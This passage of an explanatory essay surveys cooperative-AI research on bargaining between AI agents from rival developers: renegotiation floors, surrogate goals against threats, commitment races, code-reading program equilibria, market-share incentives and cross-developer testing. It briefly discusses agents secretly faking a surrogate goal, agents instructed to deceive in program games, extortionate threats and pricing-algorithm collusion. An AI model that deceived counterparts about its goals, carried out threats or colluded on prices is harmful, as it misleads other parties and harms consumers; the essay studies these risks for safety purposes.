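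Under certain conditions, each player gets at least its worst payoff among the efficient outcomes. In the asymmetric game, the efficient outcomes are B, S and any lottery between them. Player 1's worst payoff among these is 2 and player 2's is 1, so the floor is (2, 1) instead of (0, 0). The table shows the case where player 1 would play B by default and player 2 would play S. Lotteries that sometimes waste a round make the intermediate payoffs possible.

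| Player 1 accepts | Player 2 accepts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| only (4, 1) | only (2, 2) | (0, 0) |
| everything from (4, 1) down to (2, 1) | only (2, 2) | (0, 0) |
| everything from (4, 1) down to (2, 1) | everything from (2, 2) down to (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| everything from (4, 1) down to (2, 1) | anything that gives it at least 1 | (4, 1) |

Player 1 risks nothing by extending its list from (4, 1) down to (2, 1), because player 2 gets 1 in every outcome on it. If player 2 was willing to accept (4, 1), it gains nothing by now holding out for another outcome on the list. But if player 1 also listed the coin flip, which pays (3, 1.5), player 2 could gain by striking (4, 1) off its own list, so the argument goes no further than the floor.

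Each player's list also has to depend on the other's. Suppose player 2 would have agreed to (3, 0.8), which is inefficient but gives player 1 more than its floor. If player 1 always listed (2, 1) as well, the rule might pick (2, 1), and player 1 would get 2 instead of 3. Player 1 therefore adds (2, 1) only when it would otherwise get no more than 2.

The players do not need a common prior, or even accurate beliefs about each other. But each must be certain that its counterpart will not treat a program worse merely for being willing to renegotiate. Each must also be certain that, if it adds outcomes to its list, the counterpart will not remove any from its own, though the counterpart may add outcomes of the same kind. Extending the list may bring no expected gain, so DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that an indifferent player will extend it. They assume too that the players know each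 other's payoffs and can read each other's code perfectly.

The players must also use the same rule for picking from the overlap. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that the players have no conflict of interest over which rule to use, because a player can get the same result under any rule by changing its list. But separately trained systems often fail at pure coordination too, as they did in Cat and Dog, so their developers would have to agree on the rule in advance.

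More rounds of renegotiation do not guarantee a better result. Suppose each player expects the other to concede almost everything in the last round. Each then offers only a tiny improvement in every earlier round, and both finish barely above (2, 1). DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that in bargaining problems the players can end up arbitrarily close to the floor, even if every round makes both better off.

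How much the floor is worth depends on the dispute. In the booking negotiation, one efficient outcome gives the whole $90 to the site and another gives it all to the traveller, so each side's worst efficient payoff is zero, which is no better than a failed sale. In the case of the supplier's threat, the efficient outcomes are that the factory pays 10 or that nothing happens, so the floor is 0 for the supplier and −10 for the factory, compared with −50 and −100 after a stoppage.

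But the supplier would then lose nothing if a threat failed, so any chance of payment would make a threat worthwhile, whereas before the chance had to be above 5/6. The factory's developer would have a reason to refuse renegotiation with suppliers that make threats, which would violate the condition that nobody punishes renegotiation. A surrogate goal avoids this because the supplier still loses 50 if a threat fails.

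Cheaper failure can also encourage tougher bargaining. With the floor in place, the developers' earlier choice between rigid and flexible systems has these average payoffs:

| | Player 2's system insists on S | Player 2's system is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1's system insists on B | 2, 1 | 4, 1 |
| Player 1's system is flexible | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

With the floor, a rigid system never does worse than a flexible one, and it does better against a flexible counterpart. If both developers choose rigid systems as a result, they get 2 and 1. Without the floor, they averaged about 2.67 and 1.33 in the equilibrium where each chose a rigid system one third of the time. So the floor could leave both worse off on average, even though it improves the outcome of every clash. An improvement is safe only if the default behaviour stays the same, and developers may change that behaviour once they know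 that failed bargaining does less harm.

### Making the surrogate goal believable

Bob has a similar temptation, because once Alice threatens to burn money instead of attacking his business, he would do best with an agent that refuses every time. Baumann notes that threats depend on what the threatener *believes* about the target's goals, so a target might only pretend to have a surrogate goal. Alice has good reason to suspect this, and if she does, she will go back to threatening the advertisements.

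Alice could not easily catch Bob cheating by watching what his agent does. Suppose the agent should give in to 60% of threats but secretly refuses them all. Three refusals in a row would not prove this, since an honest agent would also produce them about 6% of the time, and Alice would already have burned $300. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies safe improvements that rely on promises whose breach is visible in the players' actions. One is *disarmament*, a promise not to take certain actions. For example, if a country promised not to send an army into the desert, an army there would reveal the breach. A single refusal does not reveal how much an agent minds burned money.

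Baumann suggests that an advanced threatener might simulate the target to check its goals, and that developers could build in a surrogate goal from the start. A three-step scaffold may be easier to check than a fine-tuned model, because an inspector can see whether the last step receives only the rewritten threat. Without an inspection, Alice cannot rule out that Bob has added an instruction to refuse whenever the first step detects a surrogate threat.

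If Bob's agent has a real surrogate goal but Alice does not believe in it, Bob is no worse off than he would have been without one, provided that his agent still responds to ordinary threats as before. But if the agent minds both threats equally, Alice has no positive reason to switch to burning money. As a remedy, Oesterheld and colleagues mention making the agent somewhat less likely to give in to ordinary threats. If Alice still ignores the surrogate goal, the agent will then refuse more often, and Bob will face more hostile advertising.

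## What developers could agree on before deployment

Several of the remedies described so far work only if rival developers settle something in advance, such as a rule for choosing among acceptable outcomes or a shared definition of good coordination. Clifton's April 2020 post lists three options, which differ in how much the developers have to agree on:

| Option | What the developers settle together | What each still decides alone |
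|---|---|---|
| One joint system | everything, including how much each principal's interests count | nothing |
| Separate systems chosen as a set | the learning algorithm that each will deploy, the welfare function and the punishments for departing from it | nothing that affects how the systems deal with each other |
| Procedures for high-stakes encounters | how to judge proposals, how to punish refusal of the fairest one and how to form a common credence | everything else |

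A joint system needs no enforcement, but its owners still have to bargain. In the asymmetric game, where matching on B gives payoffs of (4, 1) and matching on S gives (2, 2), they would have to choose between B and S before building anything. With separate systems, each developer also needs some way to check that the other deployed what it promised. The third option, which includes the loss-function method for fitting a common credence, requires the least of developers. However, both agents must recognise that an encounter is high-stakes. A factory's agent that treats every threat as an opening offer would never start the procedure.

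In the comments on the post, Rohin Shah objected that developers who could match their systems' priors and equilibria exactly would deploy one agent instead. Michael Dennis replied that developers might be able to coordinate on far fewer things than their agents will encounter. He also gave two reasons to want several actors: a group of systems has no single point of failure, much like data stored in several places, and no single principal holds all the power.

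Shah's objection is strong against the second option, which requires nearly as much agreement as a joint system, but weaker against the third. Choosing between B and S takes one bit of information, and two companies could agree to settle hotel bookings at the midpoint without agreeing on anything else. The difficulty is the number of such choices, since nobody can list every game the agents will play.

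Shah added that outcomes should be fairly good if even one agent knows who its partner is. If player 2's system knows that player 1's will play B, it plays B too, and the pair gets (4, 1) instead of nothing. But this also rewards the developer whose system was known to insist on B.

### The advantage of committing first

Because a rigid system does well against a flexible one, each developer wants to be the first to show that its system is rigid. In the asymmetric game, player 1's developer gets 4 per round if it goes first and 2 if it goes second, while player 2's developer gets 2 if it goes first and 1 if it goes second.

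Researchers call this contest a *commitment race*. A commitment helps only if the other side learns of it before making its own. If both developers commit without knowing what the other has done, both get nothing.

The race also encourages developers to commit before they have thought their commitments through. Suppose the asymmetric game has a third equilibrium that pays (0, 3), and each system is built to refuse to be bullied. Each counts anything below its fair share as bullying, but player 1's system uses the Nash rule, which gives it 3, and player 2's uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, which gives it 1.8. No outcome satisfies both, because when player 1 gets 3, player 2 can get at most 1.5, which is 0.3 too little. If each system punishes the other without limit, both lose everything.

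Yudkowsky has argued that commitment races arise only between agents that give in to apparent commitments. His rule avoids this by accepting unfair offers only some of the time. If player 2's system considers a coin flip between B and S fair, and player 1's system insists on B, then under the rule player 2's system accepts B slightly less than three quarters of the time. Player 2 then averages about 0.75, but would earn 1 by giving in every time. Ordinary training against a partner that always insists would therefore remove the behaviour that discourages insistence.

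The forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) proposed that an agent should not simulate its counterpart until it has made its own commitment. In April 2025, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The author now claims only that the scheme may stop a small overlap between two sides' commitments from escalating into disaster.

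Developers could also agree on a waiting period, during which each sees the other's commitment and may withdraw its own. This would prevent accidental clashes, but each would still prefer the other to withdraw. They would need a rule, such as a public coin toss, for when neither withdraws.

### Agents that read each other's code

A developer that promises to deploy a flexible system may gain by breaking its promise. In a *program game*, the promise is visible in the code, because each developer submits a program that reads the other's code before it acts. A *program equilibrium* is a set of programs from which no developer gains by changing only its own.

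*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes the simplest example, which uses a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. Both principals submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise, so both get 3. A principal that switched to any other program would face defection and get at most 1, so the agreement holds without a court or a second round.

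This equilibrium is fragile because two slightly different versions of the program, perhaps from different communities, would defect against each other (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*). Rival companies' systems would differ far more than those versions.

The *ε-grounded FairBot* does not need an exact match. It cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its action. When two of these programs meet, each simulates the other, which simulates the first, and so on. If ε is 1%, the chain ends after 100 steps on average, always in cooperation. A program that always defects against this one gets

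4ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 3ε,

which is less than the 3 from cooperating as long as ε is below 2/3. Other designs cooperate only if they find a suitable mathematical proof about their counterpart, such as a proof that it will cooperate.

Developers might choose different designs, so it matters whether these cooperate with one another. Oesterheld (2022) proves in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that FairBot and three proof-based programs all do, on one condition. PrudentBot, one of the proof-based programs, also requires proof that its counterpart would defect against an unconditional defector with at least a chosen probability. A FairBot with ε = 1% defects against one 99% of the time. If PrudentBot requires 99.5%, it defects against FairBot, so the two developers would have to compare settings.

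These programs have an easier task than bargaining agents because the Prisoner's Dilemma has one obvious form of cooperation. For other games, Moshe Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem in 2004. As Cooper and colleagues state it, a set of payoffs is possible in a program equilibrium if the players can produce it with independent strategies and each gets at least its security level. In the asymmetric game, the security levels are 4/3 for player 1 and 2/3 for player 2. Matching on B is therefore an equilibrium, as are matching on S and many outcomes that waste some rounds. Developers can use readable code to make their commitments credible, but they still have to choose which of these outcomes to commit to.

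Two developers could use the same design and still fail to coordinate. Suppose both adapt FairBot to the asymmetric game with ε = 1%, but player 1's program defaults to B and player 2's defaults to S. Each program's chain of simulations is about equally likely to end at either default, and the two chains are independent. The programs therefore choose the same action only about half the time, and players 1 and 2 receive average payoffs of 1.5 and 0.75. If both programs defaulted to B, the players would get 4 and 1 every time.

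Programs that randomise separately also cannot carry out the fair coin flip between B and S. Cooper and colleagues make this possible by giving their programs a shared source of random numbers. Developers would have to agree on that source too.

Code is less informative when the program is a large neural network, because it may be impossible to prove anything about what the network will do. Simulation avoids this problem, but each company would have to let its rivals' agents run its model. Language models could instead write short programs that act for them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well models understand such programs. They asked whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when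 the code did not reveal the strategy's name, and 84.2% when every name in the code was scrambled. Programs that randomise were harder to predict, and FairBot is one of them.

In a second experiment, agents rewrote their programs over ten rounds after reading each other's previous versions. Agents instructed to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. But all the agents ran on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, so the experiment does not show whether programs from different developers' models would be compatible. In Hayler and colleagues' Cat and Dog game, programs from different developers' models were often incompatible.

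### How market share changes a developer's incentives

A popular AI model will often advise both sides of a deal, which changes what its developer wants from an agreement. Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Really Playing?*, analyse this case mathematically. In their model, clients meet at random in many copies of the same game, and each client always follows the advice of one AI provider. The providers' shares of clients are fixed and known to all, and each provider tries to maximise its own clients' total payoff. They present this as a possible future and make no claim about current systems.

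The equilibria are the same as in the original game if each provider serves only one role in a single round, for example if one company advises only travellers and the other only booking sites. New equilibria can appear when a provider's clients meet one another.

Suppose one provider guides 90% of the clients in each role of a Prisoner's Dilemma and another guides 10%. Mutual cooperation costs each client 2, mutual defection costs each 4, and a lone cooperator loses 5 while the defector loses nothing. In the only equilibrium, the large provider tells its clients to cooperate and the small one tells its clients to defect. The averages are

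large provider: 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−5) = −2.3

small provider: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4.

The large provider would do worse by defecting, because its clients mostly meet each other and would average −4. With these payoffs, the same pattern is an equilibrium whenever the larger provider's share is above 60%.

Whether size helps a provider depends on the game. When three clients each choose one of two options and the majority splits a prize, the larger provider does better in every equilibrium. In another game, ten clients choose numbers, and a prize goes to any group of exactly four that choose the same one. In the equilibrium that Shaki and colleagues describe, a provider with four clients earns 12.25 per client, while one with five earns 9.998 per client because its fifth client cannot join the winning group.

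The same approach can show which convention a developer would favour in the asymmetric game. Suppose a developer guides a share *a* of the clients in player 1's position and a share *b* of those in player 2's. If everyone settles on B, its clients receive 4a + b in total, and if everyone settles on S, they receive 2a + 2b. The developer therefore prefers B if *b* is less than twice *a*, and S if it is more. Two general-purpose assistants with users evenly spread between the roles would both favour B, while a specialist serving only clients in player 2's position would favour S. An apparent disagreement about fairness may therefore partly reflect who each company's customers are, and may change as the customer base changes.

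This pattern depends on the assumption that shares are fixed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the small provider's clients do much better than the large provider's clients, who would therefore have a reason to switch. If enough did, the large provider's share would fall below 60% and the pattern would no longer hold. Shaki and colleagues mention switching but leave it for future work.

They also prove a folk theorem for providers that interact repeatedly, so providers face an equilibrium selection problem too. Providers can see how clients behaved overall but not which provider advised which client, so they may notice a breach without knowing who committed it. Developers would face the same difficulty in enforcing any agreement. The proof handles it by having one provider at a time make test moves at random moments. If another provider cheats at the same moment, the total deviation is larger than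 the testing provider could have caused alone, which clears the testing provider of suspicion. Real agreements could avoid much of this difficulty by requiring agents to identify their developer and version.

### What developers have published

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, and Anthropic also uses it in training. Under it, Claude should be courteous to AI agents that are not its principals if they maintain basic courtesy, but it does not have to follow their instructions and should use context to decide how to treat them. *Claude's Constitution is an excellent guide for humans too* reproduces the sentence containing this guidance.

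In the booking negotiation, this would stop the site's agent from ordering a traveller's Claude to pay $970. Claude would still have to judge whether to accept that price and whether "I cannot go below $960" is a bluff. If those judgments are left to context, they depend on what Claude learned in training. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better* criticises the constitution for not really considering communication between agents and between models.

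OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes its core as a *chain of command*, which gives policies and instructions different levels of authority to resolve conflicts between instructions from sources such as OpenAI, developers and users. This helps a system work out whose instructions to follow, but two agents can still fail to agree on a price even if each obeys its own principal perfectly.

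OpenAI also offers developers a test version of a feature that lets a main agent create subagents and exchange messages with them. These agents all use the same model, so good teamwork among them doesn't show how that model would deal with a competitor's.

Developers could use communication standards such as Google's Agent2Agent protocol to state which fairness rules an agent accepts, which random signal it uses and which version it is. The other agent would still have to decide whether to believe these statements. A verified version number would be especially useful, because the other agent could look up how that version had behaved in tests.

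### A test that pairs different developers' systems

To find clashes before release, developers would have to test their systems with one another's. The basic measurement is simple. Let J(i, j) be the total gain when company *i*'s system plays the first role and company *j*'s plays the second. The loss from pairing different companies' systems is

½ [J(i, i) + J(j, j)] − ½ [J(i, j) + J(j, i)].

Suppose both companies in the booking example build buyers and sellers. Company 1 trained its pair to settle at $955 and company 2 trained its pair to settle at $970. The gains, out of a possible $90, are:

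| | Company 1's seller | Company 2's seller |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1's buyer | 90 | 0 |
| Company 2's buyer | 90 | 90 |

The average loss is $45, but it comes entirely from one of the two mixed pairings, so the testers should report each pairing separately, as the lopsided scores in the 2021 Coin Game also suggest. They should also record each side's payoff. If a supplier threatens a factory and collects its surcharge, there is no total loss, so the extortion would not show up in the formula's result.

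The scenarios should include disputes in which the fair outcome is unclear, threats with simulated damage, and coordination games with arbitrary codes. Testers should also change the wording, language and order of the options, since each can affect which equilibrium a language model chooses. To separate mistaken priors from other causes of failure, they could ask each system for a forecast before it moves, then repeat failed encounters with accurate information about the counterpart.

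The test would need many encounters to detect rare failures. If a pair carries out a threat in one encounter out of 1,000, testers need about 3,000 encounters for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. Models from six developers form 30 mixed pairings, counting both ways to assign the roles, so each scenario would need about 90,000 encounters. Whenever one developer released a new model, ten of those pairings would need testing again.

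A neutral host could run the systems, so the developers would not have to share model weights or training data. The host would need each release candidate with the prompts and tools that customers will use. The developers would have to disclose which fairness rules they trained for and what their systems do when a counterpart refuses. The host should keep some scenarios secret so that nobody can train for them. It should also limit what competitors learn about each other's pricing. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that we generally want firms to compete on price, and cooperation between pricing algorithms can become collusion.

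The test could also start a commitment race, because a developer could use a published result to show effectively that its system insists. To reduce this advantage, the host could give all the developers their results at the same time and let them revise their systems before publication. If they revised independently, however, each might adopt the other's price, and one of the two mixed pairings would still fail, much as the cars in the traffic game would still collide if both switched sides. The developers would therefore have to agree before the test on who would change, or on a price rule that both would adopt.
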